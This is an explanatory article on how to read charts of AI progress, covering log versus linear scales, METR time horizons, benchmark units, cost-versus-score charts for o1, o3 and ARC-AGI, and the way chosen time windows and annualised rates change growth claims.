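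When Opus 4.6 is added at 12 hours and the axis is rescaled to fit, Opus 4.5 drops to a height of 8 centimetres, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drops to less than 2, and the apparent take-off moves to the new right-hand end. This happens every time, because steady exponential growth looks the same on a rescaled linear chart whatever the last date is. A sharp upward bend on a linear axis is therefore no evidence that growth has sped up. To show that, the line has to bend upwards on a log scale.

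The linear chart is still the right one for some purposes. An employer may care that the newest model handles tasks seven hours longer than the last one did, and on a log scale that step looks about the same as going from five minutes to 12. Log scales also make uncertainty look small. METR's first confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours. On a linear axis from zero to 98 hours, that interval covers 94% of the height. On a log axis from two seconds to 98 hours, it covers 23%. (Makers of charts face the same choice on the horizontal axis when it shows cost or computing power.)

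### Can readers use a log scale?

The best evidence comes from COVID-19 charts. In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 Americans a chart of US deaths on a randomly assigned linear or log scale, and asked whether deaths had increased more in the week up to 6 April or in the following six days. Their regression figures imply that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the log group (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020).

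With a made-up infection that nobody could have read about in the news, the figures were 92% and 10%. Random guesses between two periods would be right about half the time, so the log group wasn't just guessing. Most of them seem to have read a flattening line as a falling number of deaths. Someone looking at a straight line on METR's chart could make a similar mistake and conclude that AI gains the same number of hours each year.

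The participants also predicted total deaths a week ahead. Romano and colleagues classed 41% of the linear group's predictions as accurate and 30% of the log group's. They concluded that the media should use linear scales by default.

That conclusion goes further than the results do. The two questions about past deaths asked people to compare amounts, which is easier on a linear scale. A question about percentage growth might have favoured the log group. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people predicted exponential growth better with a log scale because they only had to extend a straight line, and the range of the axis no longer affected their answers. US deaths in mid-April 2020 were no longer growing at a constant rate, so Romano's log group had no straight line to extend.

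The evidence that the scale changes people's political views is weaker still. Romano and colleagues report that the linear group wanted businesses to stay closed for longer but supported closing them less strongly. Neither difference was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the chart. Because the scale had itself changed people's understanding, that adjustment can create a difference where none exists. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, a survey experiment with 2,500 Canadians, found that the scale did not affect policy support.

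### Do benchmark scores have units?

Readers of any of these scales have to assume that a unit represents the same amount at every value, which is true of minutes but may not be true of benchmark points. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmarks are grab-bags of tasks, and that the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

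Suppose tasks come in four levels of difficulty, and AI masters one more level each year. A benchmark with 25 tasks at each level would give yearly scores of 25, 50, 75 and 100. A benchmark with 10, 10, 70 and 10 tasks at the four levels would give 10, 20, 90 and 100. The first chart shows a steady climb, while the second shows a breakthrough and then a plateau, both caused by how its designers chose the tasks.

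Lizka therefore accepts benchmarks as a rough way to rank models or to check whether AI can do a particular task yet. But the slope of a line or a bend in it doesn't reliably measure progress, and a score of 50% doesn't mean AI is "halfway there".

The post uses FrontierMath, which has 300 problems, to explain why. A model that solves half of them isn't halfway to automating mathematics. If the next model scores 20 percentage points higher, it has solved 60 more problems. That could be because new training methods made it much better at mathematics, because it learned one technique that 60 similar problems needed, or for some other reason. The score alone doesn't show which, so someone has to look at which problems the model solved. Even the ranking of models is uncertain, because some do worse than others on FrontierMath's easier problems and better on its harder ones.

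Lizka thinks the objection doesn't apply to some measures. Some of these are real-world quantities, such as METR's task lengths, the profits an AI agent makes, or how much faster people work with AI than without it. Others are scores that have a meaning within the activity itself, such as Elo ratings in chess, where a 100-point lead gives an expected score of about 64% whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Lizka is also less concerned about tests that sample their tasks on a clear principle, and gives GDPval as a possible example.

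These exceptions are narrower than they look. Minutes are a natural unit of time but not of ability, so a tenfold increase in METR's horizon can be a small improvement or a large one, as Fithian's reanalysis showed. An agent that makes twice as much profit as its competitors may be only slightly better at business. An Elo lead predicts only which player will win the next game, or which model's answer voters will prefer.

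Lizka doubts that averaging many benchmarks into a composite index would cancel out their distortions. That would work if some tests had too many tasks at a certain level and others had too few. But benchmark designers all aim at what current models can almost do, so their tests may share the same distortions. Benchmarks also overlap so much that 20 with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as three independent ones.

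That guess doesn't require much overlap. If every pair of n benchmarks has distortions with a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent benchmarks. For 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3, the answer is 3.0. With the same correlation, even a thousand benchmarks would be worth only 3.3. Nobody has to accept 0.3 as the true figure, and Lizka admits to having no real background in benchmarking or statistics. But the formula shows that adding benchmarks helps only if they are built differently. A jump that appears at the same time on a mathematics exam, a set of programming jobs and an agent's profits is much better evidence of faster progress than a jump on three mathematics exams.

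Comparing dates avoids most of the problem. If one company's model reaches 60% on a benchmark in March and a rival's reaches 60% in September under the same test conditions, the rival is six months behind at that level. This gap is measured along the horizontal axis, so it doesn't depend on how much a point is worth or whether the vertical scale is linear, log or log-odds.

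## Reading charts that plot scores against cost or computing power

A chart of scores over time doesn't show how much computing power or money each score took. A company can often raise a score by running its existing model for longer or many times on the same problem. To show this effect, companies plot scores against inference compute (the computing power a model uses while answering) or its price. The horizontal axis usually has a log scale, so the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested the name "log-x chart" in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025).

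### What a straight line means

A straight line on a log-x chart means that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor. If c is the cost per task in dollars, the line is

score = a + b log₁₀ c,

where a is the score at $1 a task and b is the number of points gained each time the cost rises tenfold. Suppose a model scores 40% at $1 and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase. The table shows where its results would fall on a horizontal axis 20 centimetres wide.

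| Cost per task | Score | Distance along a log axis | Distance along a linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 0 cm | 0.02 cm |
| $10 | 50% | 6.7 cm | 0.2 cm |
| $100 | 60% | 13.3 cm | 2 cm |
| $1,000 | 70% | 20 cm | 20 cm |

The line climbs steadily on the log version, but on the linear version it rises 20 points in the first two centimetres and only 10 more over the remaining 18. Each extra point adds about 26% to the cost, which is 26 cents at the left end and about $260 at the right.

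A log scale on the horizontal axis makes diminishing returns look like steady gains, much as one on the vertical axis makes exponential growth look modest. The log-x chart isn't dishonest, though, because a linear axis would squash three of the four results against the left edge and make them unreadable.

Ord worries that exponentially rising cost is typical of brute force. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that his essay discusses, researchers ran models on each problem up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. Those results also looked fairly straight on a log-x chart between scores of about 20% and 80%. This can happen when a benchmark has similar numbers of problems that a model solves about once in 10 tries, once in 100, once in 1,000, and so on, because each tenfold increase in attempts then adds about the same number of solved problems. So a reader can't tell from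 a straight line alone whether a model reasons well or just gets a lot of tries.

### The o1 chart without numbers

OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024 with two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against inference compute. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers.

Without numbers on the compute axis, readers can't work out b. If a line rises 50 points across such a chart and the axis covers a hundredfold increase in compute, the next 20 points would take about six times as much compute. If the axis covers a ten-thousandfold increase, they would take about 40 times as much. Because OpenAI had taken so long to develop o1, Ord guessed that it did better than brute force, but he found little evidence for this in the chart.

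The missing numbers are a problem for critics too. Ord later estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more training compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. The first objection in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which summarises a reply from Epoch AI, is that this estimate comes mainly from the o1 charts.

### o3 and the thousandfold increase

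Three months later, a much more famous log-x chart showed results for OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that are easy for most people but had been very hard for language models. Versions of o1 had scored between 25% and 32%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles at a low-compute setting and 87.5% at a high-compute one.

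Many people concluded that AI had gone from about 32% to 88% in three months. Ord objected that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. Low-setting o3 used more than ten times as much compute as low-setting o1, and high-setting o3 used more than 1,000 times as much. On a log axis where each step is a factor of ten, a factor of 1,000 is only three steps to the right.

The model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle on the high setting and six on the low setting. The high setting used 172 times the compute and scored 12 points higher, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase in compute. In a later thread, Ord (2025) calculated that, for a puzzle his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes, the model wrote about 43 million words on the high setting, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

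OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which is why the chart labelled it "tuned". Some of the gain over o1 may come from that training, and OpenAI didn't publish a result without it.

ARC Prize called o3 a genuine breakthrough and argued that spending did not explain the result, because no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores. That is plausible, since GPT-4o scored only 5%. But ARC Prize also mentions that a large combination of cheap, specialised programs from its competition could score 81% on its private puzzles. Anyone who saw only the o1 and o3 dots would have thought that scores near 80% required an expensive new model.

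### Five years of progress or three months?

Ord tried to convert the extra spending into time. The high setting cost about $3,000 a puzzle, and he put the price of an untrained person at $3. Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, and that computing itself became 1.4 times cheaper. Together, these make AI about four times cheaper each year. If R is the factor by which the cost has to fall and f is the yearly reduction,

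years = log R / log f,

and log 1,000 / log 4 is almost exactly five. By this reasoning, OpenAI had shown what would be affordable in about 2030.

The Forethought essay acknowledges the calculation's weak points. Epoch's factor of three was uncertain, and it came from the cost of training models, so the cost of running them might fall faster or slower. The calculation also depends on there being enough undiscovered improvements to keep the trend going. Ord himself forecast that AI would beat 88% at human-level cost in less than six years.

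OpenAI hadn't released o3, so ARC Prize had to guess what it would charge, and later changed the price it used twice. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model, which ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop considered a closer match because of the amount of compute involved (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*). In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro.

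| Estimate | High setting, per puzzle | Multiple of a $3 human | Years to close the gap at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $3,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| March 2025 | about $30,000 | 10,000 | 6.6 |
| December 2025 | $4,560 | 1,520 | 5.3 |

After the March revision, Ord observed that o3 was barely above the trend of the o1 models, so the tuning could easily explain the difference. He was more impressed by o3-mini, which clearly beat the trend with a thousandth of the compute. But the December revision put o3's low setting at about $26 a puzzle, which moves its dot almost back to its original position at $20. The case that o3 was no more efficient than o1 therefore depended on a price that ARC Prize has since replaced.

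A price axis shows what a company charges, or what someone expects it to charge, and that price can change tenfold while the amount of computing stays the same. Even a careful publisher can mix old and new prices. ARC Prize's results table still lists $66,772 for o3's low setting on 400 public puzzles. That is ten times the $6,677 that Willison (2024) noted on the day of the announcement in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. At the newer price, the table's figure should be about $8,900. A chart made from the table would show the high setting costing 11 times as much as the low one on those puzzles, but the token counts imply about 86 times.

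### What would show a real improvement

A single high dot could be an old model run on a bigger budget, so the chart needs a line for each model, and the lines must cover some of the same costs. The vertical gap between two lines at any shared cost is the gain in score from the newer model.

The Forethought essay distinguishes three ways a new model's line can be better. It can lie further to the left, meaning the model gets the same scores for less money. It can be steeper. Or it can level off at a higher score, such as 80% instead of 40%. Ord thinks the last two are more impressive. In the earlier example, a model that is three times cheaper gains about five points at any given cost, while doubling the slope makes 10 more points cost 3.2 times as much instead of ten times. Alpha-beta pruning, an old technique that lets game-playing programs skip hopeless moves, had an effect similar to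 making the line steeper.

Ord also wants to see a line for brute-force sampling and one for people. In his example, a METR chart of machine-learning research tasks, human scores rise much faster than the AI models' scores as the time allowed increases. For ARC-AGI, the human comparison is a high score at a low price. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the first version's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task.

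ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and connects a model's results at several reasoning levels, so readers can see where extra reasoning stops helping. It leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. This keeps the chart to affordable systems but also hides results like the one o3 produced at its high setting.

### What the puzzles cost now

Ord's forecast of less than six years was correct but far too cautious. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 89.0% on the first ARC-AGI at two cents a task. The model came out on 31 July 2026, 19 months after the o3 result. If costs had fallen fourfold a year from $3,000, each task would still have cost about $320.

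How fast the cost fell depends on which o3 result the calculation starts from. It fell about 228,000-fold, or roughly 2,000-fold a year, from the high setting's $4,560, but most of that money went toward the last 12 points. It fell 1,300-fold, or about 85-fold a year, from the low setting's $26, and the DeepSeek model scores 13 points higher than that setting. The 85-fold rate is safer to quote and is still about 20 times Ord's rate.

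Cheaper chips explain little of this. Epoch AI (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, close to the 1.4 Ord assumed. His mistake was in the other factor, which has to cover everything else that lowers the price of a correct answer. That includes better algorithms and smaller models, but also lower profit margins and training on similar puzzles.

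ARC-AGI is probably an extreme case, because it is famous and developers have had years to work on this style of puzzle. The title of gu-log's article puts the general fall in inference costs at five to ten times a year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes about 3 to 4.3 years, which is much closer to Ord's estimate. So readers shouldn't use ARC-AGI's rate to estimate when an expensive result will become cheap.

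Results on the newer versions of the test make it unlikely that practice on old puzzles fully explains the higher scores. In December 2024, ARC Prize expected that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder puzzles, even with a lot of computing power. The same DeepSeek model scores 61.4% on it at four cents a task, and Claude Opus 5 scores 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limits computing power, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at about 20 cents a task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) reports a score of 87.22% using four L4 chips, a modest type of AI chip, for twelve hours. The 24% comes from the private leaderboard and the 87.22% from the public one, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the different puzzles are unlikely to account for a 63-point gap.

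High scores were expensive again at first on the third version, which replaces the static puzzles with interactive games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of about $26,000. Three months later, Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one chip for nine hours. The two systems played different sets of games under different rules, so their results shouldn't be plotted on one line either.

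In an interview recorded in May 2025, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord described the o3 result as a look "maybe a year or more into the future", which was a much better guess than 2030. His criticism of the chart doesn't depend on either date, because the chart contained no comparison at equal cost.

### How much of AI progress is extra spending?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord made the broader claim that most of the gains from the new reasoning models came from longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and extended it back to the length the older model used. The gap between the two models at that point is the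 gain at equal cost, and the rest of the improvement comes from using more tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The o3 chart lacked this kind of comparison, which shows customers how much of the improvement is available at the old price. It is less good at showing what caused the improvement. As Ord says, training also taught the newer model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. The older model might have gained very little from the same number of tokens, in which case training also caused much of the improvement in the third column. A line for the older model would settle this, but the chart has only a dot. *How well does RL scale?* predicts that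 more of AI's future progress will have to come from inference scaling, but this result is a narrow basis for that prediction because it comes from one pair of models.

Costs can also rise because models are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests putting cost as a fraction of human cost on the horizontal axis. Suppose an old model does a one-hour job for $2 that a person would do for $100, and a new model does a ten-hour job for $20 that a person would do for $1,000. On a dollar axis, the new model is a factor of ten to the right, which looks like heavier spending. On the fractional axis, both models are at 2%, and the new one is directly above the old one. The post illustrates this with invented data, so it supports a way of drawing the chart but doesn't show which kind of progress has happened. That would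 take real numbers.

In January 2026, Wiblin suggested that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from inference scaling. He partly withdrew this in July because of an analysis of METR's tests by Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Successful runs cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and that share hadn't risen as models took on longer tasks. When Woodruff counted only results that cost less than 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons grew about as fast as they did overall. The 3% figure may make models look cheaper than they are, because they probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Wiblin also points out that this is one analysis of one benchmark.

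The criticism of the o3 chart still holds after this analysis, because ARC-AGI puzzles were the same size for o1 and o3, so the thousandfold increase was more spending on the same work. But the analysis weakens the broader claim that AI progress depends on costs that will soon exceed human wages. If a model costs 3% as much as a person, a company could let it think about 30 times longer before the costs were equal. In the example at the start of this section, that would be a one-time gain of 15 points.

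Price also matters less for work that only needs doing once. A company that answers a million customer questions pays the inference cost a million times, but a mathematical proof only has to be found once, so $30,000 could be a bargain. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture on the unit distance problem. Wiblin found it hard to say how impressed to be, because OpenAI hadn't revealed how much compute it had used on open problems, including any it failed to solve, to get that one success.

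## Checking the period shown

A chart with time along the bottom has a simpler axis than a cost chart, but its maker still chooses where to start and stop, and the growth rate depends on both dates. For anything that grows at a constant percentage rate,

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(end value / start value).

The doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings. A rise from 10 minutes to 80 minutes in a year is three doublings, so the doubling time is four months.

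### One set of estimates, six growth rates

Wikipedia's *METR* article lists the time horizons METR has published, with each model's release date. The table below applies the formula to six pairs of models from that list, using 50% horizons.

| From | To | Months | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Feb 2019) | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 49 | 2 seconds to 4 minutes | 7.1 months |
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar 2024) | 12 | 4 minutes to 4 minutes | no growth |
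| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 35 | 4 minutes to 11 h 59 min | 4.7 months |
| Claude 3 Opus (Mar 2024) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 23 | 4 minutes to 11 h 59 min | 3.1 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 3 | 5 h 20 min to 11 h 59 min | 2.6 months |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 2026) | 2 | 6 h 34 min to 6 h 30 min | no growth |

A sceptic can use the second row to say that AI made no progress for a year, and an enthusiast can use the fourth to say that its horizon doubles every three months. The third and fourth rows have the same start and end values and differ only in whether they include the flat year. The last two rows cover a single winter, when the horizon of Anthropic's models more than doubled while that of OpenAI's stayed flat.

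The first row mixes two versions of METR's task suite. METR didn't run GPT-2 on the enlarged suite of January 2026, so GPT-2's two seconds come from the original tasks and GPT-4's four minutes from the new ones. On the original suite GPT-4's figure is five minutes, which makes the doubling time 6.8 months. Rounding matters about as much. METR's less rounded figure for GPT-4 on the new suite is 3.5 minutes, which gives 7.3 months. Over four years, neither difference changes the conclusion.

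The choice of suite matters more for the flat year. On the original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of five minutes and Claude 3 Opus had one of six, which implies a doubling time of nearly four years instead of no growth. The confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, so there could have been some real growth that year.

Over a few months, the version of the task suite can determine how fast progress appears. On the enlarged suite, the horizon doubled in two months, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 121 minutes for o3 in April. METR also ran both models on the old tasks with its new testing software and got 59 and 78 minutes, a rate of doubling every five months.

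The Opus 4.5 row has a similar problem. Its 5 hours 20 minutes matches METR's January figure, so it probably predates the March correction that lowered recent models' horizons. The Opus 4.6 figure includes that correction. If the correction took 10% off Opus 4.5's horizon, the doubling time would be 2.3 months. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article gave Opus 4.6's horizon as 14 hours 30 minutes (uncorrected) in its text but 11 hours 59 minutes (corrected) in its table. Pairing the figure in the text with Opus 4.5's original-suite horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes gives a doubling time of 1.9 months.

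The last point on the chart may also be only the last model METR has had time to test. METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without an estimate.

### Seven months, four months or three and a half

A line fitted through all the models depends less on the first and last ones, but it still depends on the period chosen. METR published these fits in January 2026. The last column converts the new-suite figure into growth over a year.

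| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The well-known "seven months" is the 196 days in the top row, which is closer to six and a half months. For that row, METR used the original suite's results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. "About four months" is the 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. "About three and a half months" fits the original suite's 109 days for models since 2024, but the enlarged suite gives less than three months for the same period. Later models haven't changed the longer trends much. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives METR's fitted doubling times, with data to April 2026, as about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023.

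People can cite METR for very different rates of progress, so a rate is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Wiblin says time horizons doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months since. In METR's fits, the four-month figure starts in 2023 and includes the flat year. Without that year, the doubling time is closer to three months.

### Trying every other pair of dates

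A more systematic check is to calculate a claim's support, the share of valid pairs of start and end points for which the claim holds. Asudeh and colleagues write a claim about a trend as a range for y(end) − y(start), where y is the quantity on the chart.

One of the paper's examples is the absurd claim that summers in the northern hemisphere are colder than winters. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, it was 58°F on 18 August 2012 and 66°F on 15 March. A valid comparison starts on a summer day and ends on a winter day in the same place. Moving either date by a few days reverses the result, so the claim has very little support.

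Growth rates are easiest to work with when y is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, because each doubling then adds 1 to y. "Doubles at least every four months" means that y rises by at least 3 in a year, which is at least eightfold growth. "Doubles at least every seven months" means that y rises by at least 1.71 in a year, or at least 3.3-fold growth.

For METR's estimates, this check uses the longest time horizon, for each month from March 2023 to February 2026, of any model released by then, with all values from the enlarged suite's column. If a valid pair is two months exactly 12 months apart, there are 24 valid pairs.

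| Start month | Pairs | Growth over the next 12 months | At least every 7 months? | At least every 4 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023 | 3 | 1 to 1.5-fold | no | no |
| June to August 2023 | 3 | 2.75-fold | no | no |
| September to November 2023 | 3 | 4.75 to 5-fold | yes | no |
| December 2023 to February 2025 | 15 | 9.5 to 30-fold | yes | yes |

The seven-month claim holds for 18 of the 24 pairs, a support of 0.75. The four-month claim holds for 15, or 0.63. The claim that horizons take more than a year to double holds for three, or 0.13. That last claim is cherry-picked as a description of AI progress since 2023, although in spring 2024 it would have fairly described the preceding 12 months.

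The choice of permitted dates can still determine the result. The four-month claim has a support of 1 if only start dates from 2024 onwards count, but 0 if only those from March to November 2023 count. So the measure can't resolve a disagreement about which period is relevant, but people who use it have to state which dates they are counting.

Asudeh and colleagues also start from a chosen level of support and look for the tightest statement that has it. The tightest statement covering half of these 24 pairs, measured on a log scale, is that horizons grow between 9.5-fold and 16-fold in a year. To cover three-quarters of the pairs, the range must widen to between 2.75-fold and 16-fold. *MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an interactive tool that computes support for a claim and suggests better-supported alternatives.

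The 24 pairs provide much less evidence than they seem to, because they come from only about a dozen record-setting models and each record covers several months. Support also doesn't account for the error in each estimate. But all nine failures of the four-month claim come at the start of the series, as they would if the pace had really changed.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons on a log scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted several kinds of trend to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than drawing a line through points already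 on the chart, because each trend has to predict results that weren't used to fit it.

On three of the four measures, two lines fit the data since 2023 better than a single straight line. One line was for reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and the other was for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch changed which models it counted, and when it adjusted for companies releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress.

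WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that showed faster progress rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and companies have concentrated their training.

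Some of the apparent acceleration on METR's chart may come from its scale, which is another reason not to rely on that chart alone here. The best horizon rose from four minutes to 38 between March and December 2024, and Fithian's reanalysis found that tasks of roughly 2 to 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. The scale can't explain the ECI's acceleration, because that index doesn't measure difficulty in human time.

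The choice of success threshold can make the acceleration seem to have ended. From o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.9 months, but the 80% horizon rose only from 24 minutes to 70, a doubling every 6.5 months. In March 2026, someone could have used the 80% figure to argue that progress had returned to its old rate. Claude Mythos Preview then reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which brought the 80% doubling time since o3 down to 4.1 months.

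Progress in programming and mathematics probably did speed up in 2024, but it is harder to say by how much. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as its two lines, and declined to give a precise rate. Wiblin notes that other ways of dividing the same data show a smaller change, though even on the most pessimistic reading, AI was advancing as fast in late 2025 as it ever had.

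### The Mythos jump

By spring 2026, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was probably at least 16 hours, so people looking for a change in the rate of progress turned to Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Earlier Claude models had followed a nearly straight line on that index, rising about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it roughly five months ahead of the trend. Wiblin called the graph of these scores the most shocking in the hundreds of pages Anthropic released with the model, because it seemed to show six months of progress in three.

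Over the next two months Anthropic improved the model further, and progress seemed to return to its earlier rate. By Wiblin's figures, those five months brought about as much progress as eight ordinary months.

| Window | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| The three months up to Mythos Preview | 2 times |
| The two months after it | 1 time |
| All five months | 1.6 times |

Wiblin's preferred explanation was the model's size. Anthropic had apparently trained it from scratch at perhaps five times the size of its predecessors, and larger models generally perform better. If so, each new "biggest-ever" model should bring a similar jump, after which progress should return to its old slope. He also stressed that he had only two data points, two months apart, and that another speed-up in the next release shouldn't shock anyone.

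Four months later, better evidence supported the opposite conclusion. After its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff could also see results for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support the story of a single step at Mythos, but argues that the internal ones rule it out.

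The estimate still ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices made in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Outsiders can't check the whole case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

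A year of data from more models is much stronger evidence than two months of data, so July's "back to trend" reading is out of date. Anthropic's progress has most likely sped up, by a factor that could be well below or above two.

The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes one in its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic has said that it may be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Progress was slower in 2023, so a baseline from that year would probably make the threshold easier to reach than one that starts in March 2024. The baseline also depends on how long a "sustained" period must be. Counting a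 three-month burst like the one before Mythos Preview would raise it a great deal.

### Growth "at an annual rate"

Short windows look most dramatic when someone converts them into yearly growth. If a quantity changes from a start value to an end value in m months, then

annualised growth factor = (end value / start value)^(12/m).

Wiblin reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%, and that at this rate it would equal current world GDP in early 2028. Growth of 8,400% would make revenue 85 times as large after a year, but the figure is based on only 5.5 months. In that time revenue had grown nearly eightfold (85^(5.5/12) ≈ 7.7), which is extraordinary. The annualised figure includes a further elevenfold increase that hadn't happened.

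The exponent also magnifies errors. For a 5.5-month window it is about 2.2, so if the true growth were 10% less than 7.7-fold, the annualised figure would drop from 85-fold to about 68-fold. For a one-month window the exponent is 12, and the same 10% error would reduce the annualised figure by more than 70%. One large contract or a price change can easily shift a single month's growth by 10%.

The $47 billion in revenue that Wiblin gives for May is also annualised. It is a run rate, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Wiblin calls the GDP projection naive and uses it to show how extreme the short-term trend is, but without that warning it would be a forecast.

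A longer window gives a lower growth rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's longer-term growth at about tenfold a year. Starting from $47 billion, revenue would reach world GDP (roughly $120 trillion) in early 2028 if it grew 85-fold a year, and in late 2029 if it grew tenfold. The second date is hardly more believable, so a longer window doesn't make it safe to extend a trend that far.

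Todd's figures show that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration could happen without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises.

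Suppose one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, then 222.5, then about 1,429. Its yearly growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold, although each company grows at a constant rate. Todd says the question is what happens once Anthropic brings in most of the revenue. It may keep growing tenfold, which would be a real acceleration for the industry, or slow to OpenAI's rate because it has no more market share to take.

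## Checking the fitted curve and the extrapolation

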